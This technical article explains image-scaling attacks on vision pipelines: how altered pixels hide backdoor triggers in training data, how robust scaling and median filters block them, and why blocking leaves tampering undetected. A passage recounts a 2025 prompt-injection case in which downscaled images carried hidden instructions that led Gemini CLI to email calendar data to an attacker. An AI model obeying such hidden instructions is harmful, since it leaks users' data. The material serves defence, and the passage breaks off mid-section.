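# Preventing and Detecting Tampered Training Images: Why a Blocked Attack Leaves a Dataset's Integrity Unknown

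## How a training image can look normal and still be altered

Data poisoning is the alteration of training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. In computer vision, the training data are images, usually with a label or caption that names what each one shows. Developers take many of these images from the open internet or buy them from vendors. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of CLIP, a model that links pictures to text and was trained on 400 million image-text pairs gathered online. Nobody can look through that many pictures, and looking would not help much against image-scaling attacks. In these attacks, the attacker makes changes that are hard to see at full size but produce different content when software shrinks the image. Most training pipelines shrink their images, so a model can be trained on a different picture from the one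 a person approved.

Engineers can stop this attack, mostly by choosing a better method of shrinking images. But stopping it does not reveal whether somebody tampered with the images, which a person who has to vouch for a collection may need to know before training on it or publishing it. Preventing the attack and detecting it are separate tasks because of how the alteration works.

### Why training pipelines shrink images

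A neural network for image recognition usually accepts images of only one size. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the image-scaling attack, examined nine well-known models and found that all of them had a fixed input size. VGG19 and ResNet take 224×224 pixels, Inception V3 and V4 take 299×299, and LeNet-5, an old digit-recognition model, takes 32×32. Photographs are nearly always larger. Even developers who control the camera can face this mismatch. Nvidia's sample self-driving models took 200×66 pixels, while the cameras Nvidia recommended for them produced images from 320×240 to 1928×1208.

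Machine-learning programs often shrink images without the developer asking for it. Xiao and colleagues read sample programs for TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch, three popular machine-learning frameworks, and all of them resized images implicitly. A developer may therefore never have chosen the scaling configuration, meaning the resizing algorithm, the software library and the output size. The library matters because an algorithm with the same name can behave differently in different libraries. PyTorch uses the Pillow library, Caffe uses OpenCV, and TensorFlow has its own code. The scaling ratio is the original side length divided by the side length after shrinking, so an image that goes from 896×896 to 224×224 pixels has a ratio of 4.

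Newer systems that combine vision and language still resize images, so the problem isn't limited to older networks. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, point out that human annotators judge the full-resolution image while the model receives only the preprocessed version. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, got such models to pick up instructions that became readable only after shrinking, though average success dropped from 58.75% under severe shrinking to 6.85% at 224×224.

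### Data poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Zeng and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by what the attacker changes: only the labels, only the images, or both. Changing only the labels, such as labeling some cats as dogs, mostly makes a model less accurate. The more worrying use of poisoning is the backdoor, a learned response to a pattern the attacker chooses, called the trigger.

The standard example is BadNets, an attack that Gu and colleagues published in 2017 and that Reif (2024) describes in *The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification*, a report from the German Aerospace Center. The attacker stamps a trigger, such as a yellow square or a flower sticker, on some training images and changes their labels to a target class of the attacker's choice. During training, the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. It then assigns the target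 label to any image that carries the trigger but classifies other images correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test on clean images does not reveal the backdoor.

An attack that changes labels in this way is called a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep labels that match what they appear to show, which makes them much harder to pick out.

An attack can succeed by poisoning a very small share of the training set. Zeng and colleagues cite dirty-label attacks that worked with 0.01% of the training set, and a clean-label backdoor that needed 0.05% of Tiny ImageNet, a common research dataset. For generative AI, Vassilev put the share at roughly 0.001% in 2025 slides for the US standards institute NIST. These figures come from particular attacks on particular models and do not carry over to every dataset, but they show why spot checks are weak. In a collection of a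 million images, 0.01% is 100 images, and inspecting 1,000 random images gives only about a one-in-ten chance of finding any of them.

### What people notice when they check images by eye

In an audit by eye, a person usually looks at an image, often with its label or caption, and accepts or rejects it. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) imitated this with batches of 25 poisoned and 25 original images, shown one at a time. It asked evaluators to judge each image as a model trainer would, based on its quality, how well it fit the text, and whether it looked manipulated.

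How well people can spot an altered image depends heavily on what the attacker changed. Plain triggers are easy to spot. In *WaNet* (2021), Nguyen and Tran explained several backdoor methods to 40 people, then asked them to judge whether traffic-sign images were genuine. The earlier methods, included for comparison, fooled them in at most 7.7% of answers. Nguyen and Tran's own trigger, a slight warping of the picture, fooled them on 38.6% of the altered images, where guessing would give 50%.

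Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and prepared 16 sets of 1,000 small images, using a different attack to poison 10% of the images in each set. Three experts checked each set, with the label shown next to every image. They caught 91.67% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the labels, and did about as well when the attacker had changed both label and image. When the attacker had changed only the image, they missed more than 86%, hardly better than guessing, which would miss about 90%. They also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images. At that false positive rate, a collection of a million images would produce about 90,000 false alarms.

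Zeng and colleagues used only CIFAR-10, a research dataset of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, so their percentages may not hold for ordinary photographs. But *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a similar result on both low- and high-resolution datasets. Twenty people who had learned what triggers typically look like tried to pick the one poisoned image out of five and did no better than chance.

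An integrity hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any byte of the file changes. Checking it shows whether the file has changed since someone computed the hash, but an image that an attacker altered before then will still match its hash.

In all these studies, the picture that people looked at contained the altered content, however faint. Image scaling lets an attacker remove the recognisable part of that content from the picture.

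### The image-scaling attack

Xiao and colleagues described the attack in terms of four images. The source image is the original picture, which people should believe they are seeing. The target image is the picture the attacker wants after shrinking, and it is the same size as the model's input. The attack image is the altered file, which looks like the source but shrinks to the target. The output image is what the scaling step actually produces, which the attacker wants to be nearly identical to the target.

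In one well-known demonstration, the source image showed a sheep and the target image showed a wolf. A person who opened the altered file saw the sheep, but image-recognition programs shrank the image and labeled it a wolf. The attack worked against the default resizing in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, and against online image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent.

Two requirements pull against each other here. The attack image has to resemble the source, and it has to shrink to the target. Either one is trivial alone: leaving the source untouched satisfies the resemblance, and pasting the target over the source satisfies the shrinking. Researchers combine them into a constrained minimisation. Write S for the source, T for the target and Δ for the change that the attacker adds, so that the attack image is A = S + Δ. The attacker then looks for the Δ that solves

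minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε,

with every pixel of A staying in the range from 0 to 255 that an ordinary image file can store. The quantity to minimise is the sum of the squared changes over all pixels, which keeps A close to S. The condition says that after shrinking no pixel may differ from the target by more than a small tolerance ε. The sum of squares is only a stand-in for what a person would notice, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, so a small value does not guarantee an invisible change.

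The attacker needs to know the resizing algorithm and the output size, but doesn't need the model, its features or the rest of the training data. An insider would already know the algorithm and size. An outsider could find them without much difficulty, since common libraries offer only a handful of resizing options and published models state their input size.

The attacker chooses how much of the shrunken image to change. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) distinguishes a global change, which replaces the whole shrunken image, from a local change, which affects only a small part, such as a trigger in one corner.

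*Decamouflage* (2020) describes how a global change can deceive a face-recognition system. The attacker wants to pass as the administrator and chooses black-framed glasses as the trigger. The attacker takes pictures of two other people, Alice and Bob, wearing such glasses and hides each picture inside a photograph of the administrator. Whoever assembles the dataset sees the administrator's face, correctly labelled, and has no reason to reject it. Shrinking the photographs reveals the hidden pictures, so the network receives images of Alice and Bob in glasses, labelled as the administrator. When a stranger called Eve later puts on the glasses, the system identifies her as the administrator.

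Xiao and colleagues had already named data poisoning as a likely use of their attack, but said they had no evidence that anyone had done this.

### Why a few pixels control the shrunken image

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Preprocessing* that the minimisation has a good solution because many scaling algorithms read only some of the pixels. If the shrunken image depended on every pixel in the original, an attacker would have to change most of the original to alter the shrunken version, and people would see the changes.

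A scaling algorithm computes each pixel of the small image as a weighted average of the pixels inside a window on the large image. The weighting is called a kernel, and the size of the window is the kernel width, σ. For the next pixel, the algorithm moves the window by a step equal to the scaling ratio, β. When the step is longer than the window is wide, the window skips some pixels, and these have no effect on the small image. Quiring, Klein and colleagues illustrate this with a row of nine pixels and a window of width 2. The first output pixel is the average of the third and fourth original pixels, the second is a copy of the seventh, and the other six original pixels have no effect.

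For a whole image they bound the share r of pixels that the algorithm reads:

r ≤ (σₕ · σᵥ) / (βₕ · βᵥ)

The subscripts stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. The bound is the product of the two kernel widths divided by the product of the two scaling ratios. If the result is 1 or more, the windows meet or overlap and the bound rules nothing out. In OpenCV and TensorFlow, the widths are fixed at 1 for nearest-neighbour scaling (which copies single pixels), 2 for bilinear and 4 for bicubic. For square images, these widths give the following shares.

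| Algorithm (kernel width) | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour (1) | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Bilinear (2) | up to all | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Bicubic (4) | up to all | up to all | 1/4 |

Doubling the ratio cuts the share of relevant pixels to a quarter of what it was. An attacker who can choose the source image's size can therefore make that share as small as the pipeline's size limits allow.

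A very small case makes the effect concrete. Take a block of 4×4 pixels in a greyscale image, where 0 is black and 255 is white, and let every pixel have brightness 200, a light grey. Nearest-neighbour scaling with a ratio of 4 turns this block into a single pixel by copying one of the sixteen. Now set that one pixel to 20, almost black, and leave the other fifteen alone:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
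| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | 200 | **20** | 200 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The pixel position in the table is only an illustration, since the position the algorithm reads depends on the library. The shrunken value is 20 instead of the original 200. One pixel in sixteen determines the output, which matches the bound of (1·1)/(4·4) = 1/16. The minimisation gives the same result. With a target of 20 and no tolerance, the smallest change lowers that one pixel by 180 and leaves the others as they are, because changing them would add to the sum of squares without affecting the output.

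An 896×896 image contains 224×224 blocks of 4×4 pixels. An attacker who sets one pixel in each block controls all 50,176 pixels of the shrunken image and leaves more than 750,000 of the original pixels unchanged.

People might notice near-black dots on a light grey surface, which are close to the worst case for the attacker. Xiao and colleagues warn that dark dots give the attack away when the source is white and the target black, so a careful attacker picks a source and a target of similar brightness. *TransCAB* (2022), on backdoors in object detection, reports that a higher scaling ratio also makes the attack image harder to notice. Quiring, Klein and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people and asked whether they could see the object in the source, the one in the hidden target or an unrelated one. Participants missed most attack images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow once the ratio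 exceeded 5, but they always spotted the hidden picture with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, whose windows widen as the ratio grows.

### Hidden poison in a training set

Image-scaling attacks had been used to fool finished models before *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) became the first study to combine them with the poisoning of training sets. Quiring and Rieck considered, among other situations, an insider who can change a company's training images but has no access to the training process or the model. Most poisoning left visible traces in the images, so colleagues who looked through them might notice it. Hiding the traces would remove that risk, if the poisoning still worked.

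Quiring and Rieck tested this on CIFAR-10 images, which they first enlarged to 256×256 pixels because the originals are already as small as the network's input. The pipeline then shrank the images back to 32×32, a ratio of 8, which is similar to what large photographs need in practice. It used bilinear scaling, TensorFlow's default, which at this ratio reads at most one pixel in sixteen, the same share as in the 4×4 block. The trigger was a filled black square in the lower-left corner, and they gave the poisoned images the target class's label. They repeated the experiment with each of the ten classes as the target and averaged the results.

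With the square visible and 5% of the training data changed, the backdoor made the network assign the target label to nearly every test image with the square. Accuracy on unmodified images barely changed. Hiding the square with an image-scaling attack, first only in the test images and then in the training images as well, did not change the success rate. This is expected, because the network receives practically the same picture after the image is shrunk, whether or not the square was hidden.

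The attack did not hide the trigger perfectly. A black square contrasts sharply with its surroundings, and the attack left a patch of odd noise in the corner, though Quiring and Rieck thought a quick audit would miss it. The wrong labels are easier to notice, at least in this version of the attack. A picture of a frog labeled "truck" is wrong whether or not the trigger is visible, and the experts in Zeng and colleagues' study caught wrong labels nine times out of ten.

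In the clean-label variant, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image, such as a photograph of a dog, as a cat. Following a method by Shafahi and colleagues, Quiring and Rieck blended the dog into cat pictures at 30% opacity and kept the correct label, "cat". A network that trains on enough of these pictures learns to classify the dog as a cat, and at test time the attacker submits the dog photograph unchanged. In the ordinary version of the attack, a faint dog is still visible in the cat pictures. To hide it, Quiring and Rieck used each untouched cat picture as the source and its blended version as the target, so that the dog appeared only after the image was shrunk.

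Across 50 random pairs of classes, hiding the dog only slightly affected the success rate, which still rose with the number of modified images. This time, an auditor would see a cat labeled "cat". The added content was not noticeable even on close inspection, because a weak change spread over the whole image becomes fine noise instead of a dark patch.

Quiring and Rieck acknowledge that their experiments were small. They used a simple network and a plain, unoptimised square as the trigger, so they had to poison as much as 5% of the data, while other backdoors need only a small fraction of that. Their large pictures were enlargements of tiny ones, so the results are limited evidence of how well the attack hides in sharp photographs. But the attack does not depend on the model or the kind of poison, and in principle it can conceal other triggers just as well. Reif later tried it on traffic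 signs, using a trigger that is invisible in the training files and that an attacker could then reproduce as a sticker on a real sign.

A defender can use prevention or detection. Prevention is a step in the pipeline that keeps an alteration from taking effect, and it is applied whether or not an alteration is present. The main example is robust scaling, in which every original pixel contributes to the scaled image. Detection is a test for whether somebody has altered an image or a dataset. Both have to account for an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the alteration to it.

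## How prevention blocks the alteration during training

An image-scaling attack depends on a scaling step that reads only a few of the original pixels. A developer can remove that weakness by switching to a scaling method that reads all of them, or by keeping the old method and overwriting the pixels it would read. Quiring and colleagues tested both approaches in 2020. The filters they designed for the second approach can also detect attacks.

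### Robust scaling

A window of fixed width skips pixels once the scaling ratio exceeds that width. The remedy is to widen the window along with the ratio, so that the kernel width σ is never smaller than the scaling ratio β:

σ ≥ β

Even when an algorithm covers every pixel, most kernels give very little weight to pixels near the edge of the window, so an attacker can still concentrate on the heavily weighted ones in the middle. Quiring and colleagues therefore add the condition that an ideal algorithm gives every pixel in the window the same weight.

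Area scaling meets both conditions. Its window is as wide as the scaling ratio, and each output pixel is the plain average of the pixels inside the window. In the 4×4 block from the previous section, fifteen pixels have brightness 200 and the attacker has set one to 20. Area scaling turns the block into

(15 · 200 + 20) / 16 = 188.75,

which is still a light grey. Nearest-neighbour scaling gave 20.

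Bilinear scaling with a fixed width of 2 falls in between. At a ratio of 4, OpenCV averages the middle four pixels of the block, including the altered one, so the result is 155. An attacker who sets all four to 20 gets exactly 20 without changing the other twelve pixels. Fixed-width bicubic scaling uses the whole block at this ratio but gives more weight to the middle pixels, and at higher ratios it also skips pixels.

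To make area scaling produce 20, the attacker has to lower the sum of the sixteen values from 3,200 to 320. Lowering every pixel by 180 would do it. The attacker could also change only fifteen pixels, the minimum, by turning fourteen black and darkening another. Either way, the light grey block becomes dark, and a person looking at the full-size image would see it.

The original attack works on rows and columns separately and does not apply to area scaling, so Quiring and colleagues tried both kinds of change on real photographs. One version spread the change over each block, while the other changed as few pixels as possible to black or white. Both produced the target after shrinking every time, but the target was always visible in the full-size image too. The second version had to change about half the pixels in most images, and 28% in the most favourable ones. Even when they chose the source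 image that best suited each target, the target remained visible in all 100 of the best pairs.

Pillow comes close to area scaling by using wide windows, which are 2β wide for bilinear scaling, 4β for bicubic and 6β for Lanczos (a sharper weighted average). The weights are unequal, but the windows overlap heavily, so a change made for one output pixel also alters its neighbours. Quiring and colleagues tried to get around this by letting the attack change two pixels freely and the rest by at most 10 brightness levels. Across 120 image pairs, this never worked against bilinear scaling and worked once against bicubic, with the target plainly visible.

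An attacker can exploit a further weakness of fixed-width algorithms by choosing the size of the image. In OpenCV, if the ratio is an odd whole number, the centre of every window lands exactly on a pixel and all the neighbouring pixels get zero weight. Bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos scaling then copy single pixels, just as nearest-neighbour scaling does. A developer might choose bicubic scaling for its wider window, but it would still read only one pixel in 25 when shrinking a 1120×1120 image for a 224×224 model. In the 2019 version of TensorFlow that Quiring and colleagues examined, every whole-number ratio had this effect. TensorFlow seems to have since adopted OpenCV's placement of the window centres, judging by the worked example on the current reference page for its resizing function, *tf.image.resize*.

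Area scaling has the drawback of leaving traces of the attack in the scaled image. In the 4×4 block, the result is 188.75 instead of 200 because the altered pixel still counts for one sixteenth of the average. In photographs, these traces are faint. They were too weak to make the network predict the attacker's target, but they sometimes caused a wrong prediction, though Quiring and colleagues don't say how often.

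### Repairing the image before scaling

The second approach replaces the altered pixels instead of diluting them. Given the scaling algorithm and the output size, a program can work out exactly which pixels the scaling step will read. An attacker would have changed those pixels, and the ones around them are probably genuine. The program blocks the attack by filling in the pixels from their surroundings, because deleting them would leave nothing to scale.

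For each of these pixels, the selective median filter places a window around it that is twice the scaling ratio on each side. It ignores any other pixels in the window that the scaling step will read, since the attacker may have changed those too. It then replaces the pixel with the median of the remaining values. The original scaling algorithm then runs on the repaired image.

For the 4×4 block, the ratio is 4 and the window is 8×8, so it extends into the neighbouring blocks. Suppose those blocks are the same light grey, with one altered pixel each. Nearest-neighbour scaling reads four of the window's 64 pixels, including the one under repair. The other 60 all have brightness 200, so the median is 200, and the scaling step copies that value. The repair is perfect here because the surface is uniform. In a photograph, the median is an estimate, and it can erase genuine detail at a pixel the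 scaling step reads.

The median works well here because a few extreme values barely change it. To force it down to 20 in this window, the attacker would have to darken 31 of the 60 remaining pixels. The windows also overlap, so it is harder to change one median without affecting the next.

The selective random filter uses the same window but replaces the pixel with one chosen at random from that window. In the uniform block, this also gives 200. In a photograph, it adds some noise, and the result can differ slightly each time the same file is filtered. If an attacker changes a third of the pixels in a window, there is about a one-in-three chance that the filter will pick the planted value for that pixel.

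The random filter's noise is acceptable because the filter is fast. The median filter takes time proportional to |P| · βₕ · βᵥ, where |P| is the number of pixels that the scaling step reads, because it processes a whole window for each pixel. Doubling the scaling ratio in both directions makes every window four times as large. The random filter makes one draw per pixel, so its time is proportional to |P| whatever the ratio. Quiring and colleagues timed area scaling and both filters on 2,000 images. All three were clearly slower than nearest-neighbour scaling, but almost ten times faster than passing an image once through VGG19, the recognition network they used. The delay hardly matters when a pipeline trains a large network, but it could matter in a real-time system with a small one.

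### How well the filters worked

Quiring and colleagues took 600 source images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and paired each with a random target image from a different class. The scaling ratios ranged from 2 to 10. An attack counted as successful only if VGG19 recognised the target in the shrunken image and people looking at the full-size version did not notice it. The researchers then tested the filters against the types of attack that had met both conditions, which were attacks on nearest-neighbour scaling in all three libraries and on bilinear and bicubic scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow.

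None of these attacks survived either filter. The table shows how often the network then gave the answer it would have given for the untouched source image, and how often unaltered images kept their original prediction after filtering. It gives a range where the libraries differed.

| Scaling algorithm | Median filter, attack images | Median filter, unaltered images | Random filter, attack images | Random filter, unaltered images |
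|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 99.6–100% | 99.0–99.6% | 88.1–89.3% | 89.1–90.4% |
| Bilinear | 100% | 98.9–99.4% | 97.7% | 97.7–98.0% |
| Bicubic | 100% | 99.2–99.4% | 91.4–91.7% | 92.0–93.4% |

The random filter does about as badly on unaltered images as on attack images, so its errors come from its own noise rather than from remnants of the attack. Quiring and colleagues call the loss small, but with nearest-neighbour scaling the filter changes the prediction for roughly one in ten unaltered images, which is a lot for a step that will mostly run on such images.

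In tests against the median filter, an adaptive attacker changed neighbouring pixels until the median matched the planted value. The filter blocked the attack until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window, and the random filter required even more changes. Changes this extensive were obvious, since even 20% left clear traces of the hidden picture. The 36 people in the user study spotted the attack on the median filter in the vast majority of cases.

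These results are strong, but they are not a guarantee. Quiring and colleagues proved that their attack on the median uses the fewest possible changes when windows do not overlap, but the filter's windows do overlap. They also could not derive a general limit that holds for every pair of images.

The tests also did not cover poisoned training data, since VGG19 was already trained and every target was a complete picture. A backdoor trigger may occupy only one corner of an image. Overwriting 40% of the pixels in a small patch damages far less of the image than overwriting 40% everywhere, and a person checking thousands of files could miss it. The attacker would gain less because the trigger would no longer be well hidden, but the user study does not show that people would notice it.

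### Choosing between them

Area scaling is usually the easier choice for a new training run. It often takes a single changed argument in the resizing call, and the developer doesn't need to know where an attacker might have altered the image. The main concern is blur, because a plain average can smooth away structure that helps a network recognise objects. *Concepts*, a page of Pillow's documentation, gives the library's version of area scaling, called "box", one star for the quality of shrunken images. Bicubic gets three stars and Lanczos four, but both are slower. Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling wherever the equal weighting does not hurt later steps. A developer can check this by training with it and comparing accuracy.

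The median filter makes more sense when the scaling step has to stay as it is. A model that learned from images shrunk in one way may do worse on images shrunk in another, and one library can't always imitate another. In *Anti-aliased downscaling in opencv for ML preprocessing, is it possible?*, a user of OpenCV's forum complains that they can't get even close to the default results of Pillow and torchvision. The filter doesn't change the scaling algorithm, and it removes the traces that area scaling leaves behind. But it has to match the scaling configuration exactly. If someone later changes the output size or the library, the scaling step will read different pixels, and the filter will repair the wrong ones.

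With either choice, the protection has to be in place the first time anyone shrinks the image. Many teams store a reduced copy of their dataset to save space. If they made that copy with an unsafe method, any attacked image in it now shows the hidden picture, and robust scaling during training will preserve that picture.

### What current libraries do by default

Many developers never choose a scaling algorithm, so whether they are protected depends on the defaults. The relevant setting is often called antialiasing, which means smoothing an image as it shrinks so that fine detail does not turn into false patterns. Library maintainers introduced it to improve image quality. It usually works by widening the kernel as the scaling ratio grows, which also stops an attacker from controlling the result with a few pixels.

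| Library | Default method | Antialiasing by default | Does the default skip pixels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchvision | Bilinear | On | No |
| Pillow | Bicubic | Always on for this method | No, except for some image types |
| OpenCV | Bilinear | No such option | Yes, at ratios above 2 |
| TensorFlow | Bilinear | Off | Yes, at ratios above 2 |

Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, has become safer by turning antialiasing on by default since version 0.17, according to PyTorch's *Resize* reference page. Earlier versions always smoothed images in Pillow's format, but smoothed tensors, the number arrays that PyTorch computes with, only if the developer asked for it. PyTorch made the change so that both formats would behave alike, and does not mention security. Projects that resize tensors without antialiasing remain exposed, whether they rely on an older version's default or switch antialiasing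 off.

Pillow has smoothed images in its bilinear and bicubic modes for much longer, since version 2.7.0 according to its release notes, but it doesn't use those modes by default for every image. *python PIL resize*, a repost of Pillow's reference text, lists nearest-neighbour as the default for pure black-and-white images, for images that store their colours in a palette, and for some 16-bit formats. Palette images are common among PNG and GIF files. If a pipeline shrinks them before converting them to full colour, it reads a single pixel for each output pixel. Converting them first avoids this.

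OpenCV and TensorFlow still have unsafe defaults. OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations* recommends area scaling for shrinking images because the result generally looks best, but the resizing function defaults to bilinear scaling. TensorFlow leaves antialiasing off by default. When a developer turns it on, the kernel widens with the scaling ratio. The resizing function in Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, has the same defaults.

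The last column of the table follows from the documentation and from the kernel widths that Quiring and colleagues found in older versions. Nobody appears to have repeated their full attack tests on the current releases. A developer can check for skipped pixels by shrinking a uniform grey image with one altered pixel, then repeating the test with that pixel in different positions. If the output stays the same for some positions, the scaling step ignores the pixels there.

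### Unsafe scaling in production systems

Safe scaling options had existed for years when Trail of Bits, a security research firm, found the weakness in widely used AI products. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025) describes how the firm hid written instructions in images that looked harmless at full size. The instructions became readable when the product shrank the image for its model, and the model then followed them. The attack targeted finished systems, not training data, but it relied on the same flaw in the scaling step.

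In the most serious demonstration, a user uploaded an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which then emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The researchers had connected the assistant to Zapier, a service that links applications, using a configuration that approved every action automatically. The hidden instructions also worked in Gemini's web interface and programming interface, in Vertex AI Studio, in Google Assistant on an Android phone, and in Genspark, an AI product from another company. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image, which was different from the one the model received.

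The researchers worked out how each product shrank its images by submitting test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and studying the resulting distortions. Keeping the scaling configuration secret is therefore weak protection.

Trail of Bits disagrees with Quiring and colleagues about the remedy. It argues that looking for the least vulnerable algorithm is not a robust approach, and recommends limiting upload size so that no shrinking is necessary. Where shrinking is unavoidable, it recommends showing users the image exactly as the model receives it. The disagreement comes partly from what the attacker is hiding. Text is easier to hide than a whole photograph, because it needs only enough contrast to be legible and can be placed in a large dark area. But the firm demonstrated its attacks on nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, and gives no example that defeats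 area scaling. Its objection is a good reason not to treat any algorithm as a complete defence against hidden instructions, but a weaker reason for someone preparing training data to stay with a method that skips pixels.

It is unclear whether the affected companies have changed how their products shrink images. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* covered the finding without a response from any of them. According to a second-hand summary by AllMind AI, a market-news site, Google acknowledged the research but attributed the risk to users who switch off safeguards. Trail of Bits, however, says the automatic approval came from the default configuration for Zapier's connector. Google's *mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes measures such as checking responses a second time and removing suspicious links. These may stop a hidden instruction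 from doing harm, but they don't change how images are scaled.

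## Why a blocked attack leaves no record that the data was altered

The claim that prevention leaves a dataset's integrity unknown goes back to a 2020 remark by Quiring and Rieck. After describing two early ways to detect image-scaling attacks, they noted without elaborating that a prevention step stops the attack but "would not uncover that the dataset was manipulated". Quiring and colleagues repeated the point in their 2023 study of detection methods and called it a clear disadvantage of prevention, for example for a team that trains on public images or releases its own. They wanted detection to complement prevention.

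The claim is right about prevention as pipelines normally run it. As a claim about the filters themselves it is too strong.

### What the shrunken images can reveal

Robust scaling and the repair filters take in an image and return an image, without classifying it as altered or clean. They don't need to classify it because they run the same computation on every file. The median filter, for example, recalculates each pixel that the scaling step will read, whether or not anyone has changed it. Because these defenses don't test whether a file is suspicious, they produce no finding to log.

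Someone could still check the shrunken images for signs of tampering afterwards, but better prevention leaves fewer signs to find. In the 4×4 block used earlier, the attacker changed one pixel from 200 to 20. After the median filter and nearest-neighbour scaling, the altered and unaltered blocks both become a single pixel of brightness 200. Even an integrity hash of the shrunken image would be the same in both cases.

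Prevention also removes a clue that a successful attack might have left. In the face-recognition example, if the attack succeeds, the system admits a stranger in black-framed glasses as the administrator, and somebody may eventually ask why. If the pipeline blocks the hidden pictures, the system rejects the stranger and nobody has a reason to re-examine the training images. The altered files stay in the dataset, where they can still harm the next team that shrinks them with an unsafe method.

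Probability theory gives an exact limit on what anyone can learn from the output alone. Let P be the probability distribution of the outputs for altered images, and Q the distribution for the same images without the alteration. A test flags some set A of possible outputs. Its hit rate, the share of altered images that it catches, is then P(A), and its false positive rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap that any choice of A can produce:

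TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, taken over all sets A

("sup" can be read as "maximum" here). The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. No test can beat the largest possible gap, so

hit rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

This holds for every test that uses only the output, including a neural network trained for the purpose. Suppose the distance is 0.05 and the test wrongly flags 1% of clean images. It can then catch at most 6% of the altered ones. In a collection of a million similar images, of which 100 are altered, it would on average find at most six of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

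Perfect prevention makes every altered file identical to what its source image would have become. P and Q are then the same distribution, so the distance between them is zero. A detector's hit rate therefore equals its false positive rate, which is no better than flagging files at random.

The argument covers pictures but not their labels. In Quiring and Rieck's backdoor experiment, the attacker also changed the labels, and no scaling method changes them back. Even when the trigger is blocked, the training set still contains a clean picture of a frog labelled "truck". A check for wrong labels might find it, but would not show that the file contained a hidden trigger, because honest mistakes also produce wrong labels. In the clean-label version, the labels are correct, so they don't reveal the attack.

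### Traces that nobody looks for

Real prevention is imperfect, and its imperfections could be considered a record of the alteration. Area scaling turned the altered block into 188.75 instead of 200, so P and Q differ, and a test could in principle use that difference to detect tampering.

188.75 is an ordinary light grey, so someone who has only the shrunken image can't tell that the value should have been 200. An ordinary training pipeline doesn't check, either. It passes the pixels to the network, computes the error, adjusts the weights and moves on to the next batch. If the trace causes a wrong prediction, that error is averaged with those from many other images and doesn't stand out. Using the trace is a form of detection, because somebody has to design a test for it, choose a threshold and store the results.

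A visible flaw in the prevention step need not point to tampering, because some flaws also appear with clean images. For instance, the random filter changes the network's prediction almost as often for unaltered images as for attack images. Even a test that had the correct prediction for every image and flagged each deviation would therefore do little better than chance. A test that used the pixels directly might do better.

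Faint traces can add up across a collection. If k altered images each independently contribute a distance of d, the distance between the altered collection and its clean version can be as large as k · d. A hundred images at 0.001 each could give up to 0.1, which is still too small for reliable detection, but ten thousand might let a careful analyst conclude that the collection had probably been altered, though not which files were responsible. If prevention is perfect, the sum is zero however many images the attacker altered.

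### Comparing the output with the raw file

A better objection is that a repair filter, which is meant for prevention, can also detect tampering, with no change to its code, if its output is compared with its input. In the altered block, the median filter raises one pixel from 20 to 200, a difference of 180. In the unaltered block, it replaces 200 with 200, so the difference is 0.

A similar comparison works for area scaling, which doesn't repair individual pixels. If a program shrinks the altered block with each method, nearest-neighbour scaling gives 20 and area scaling gives 188.75. Both give 200 on the unaltered block.

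None of this contradicts the bound, which applies to tests that use only the filter's output. Anyone with the raw file always has at least as much information, because they can run the filter and then apply any output test. The raw file can't be recovered from the output, because the repaired pixel is 200 whether the original was 200, 90 or 20.

Quiring and colleagues apply this idea in their 2023 list of detection methods. The list includes the median and random filters from the earlier work on prevention, each paired with a standard measure of how similar two images are. These measures include PSNR, which is based on the average squared difference between pixels, and SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. So when Quiring and colleagues write that prevention mechanisms cannot show that an attack is going on, they must mean the mechanisms on their own, because their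 list uses the same filters for detection.

The pipeline loses the evidence when it discards the raw file or never makes the comparison. A team can keep a record by storing one number per file, the size of the difference, before it replaces the originals with reduced copies. It can no longer do this if it has already deleted the originals and made the copies with a working prevention step.

The comparison is less clear in a photograph than in the uniform block. The median also smooths away real detail, so even an untouched photograph produces differences, and someone has to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

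### A guarantee that holds whether or not anyone tampered

Defences unrelated to scaling have the same gap. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a way to protect a classifier against arbitrary changes to a limited number of training samples. The method splits the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each, and classifies every new image by a vote among the networks.

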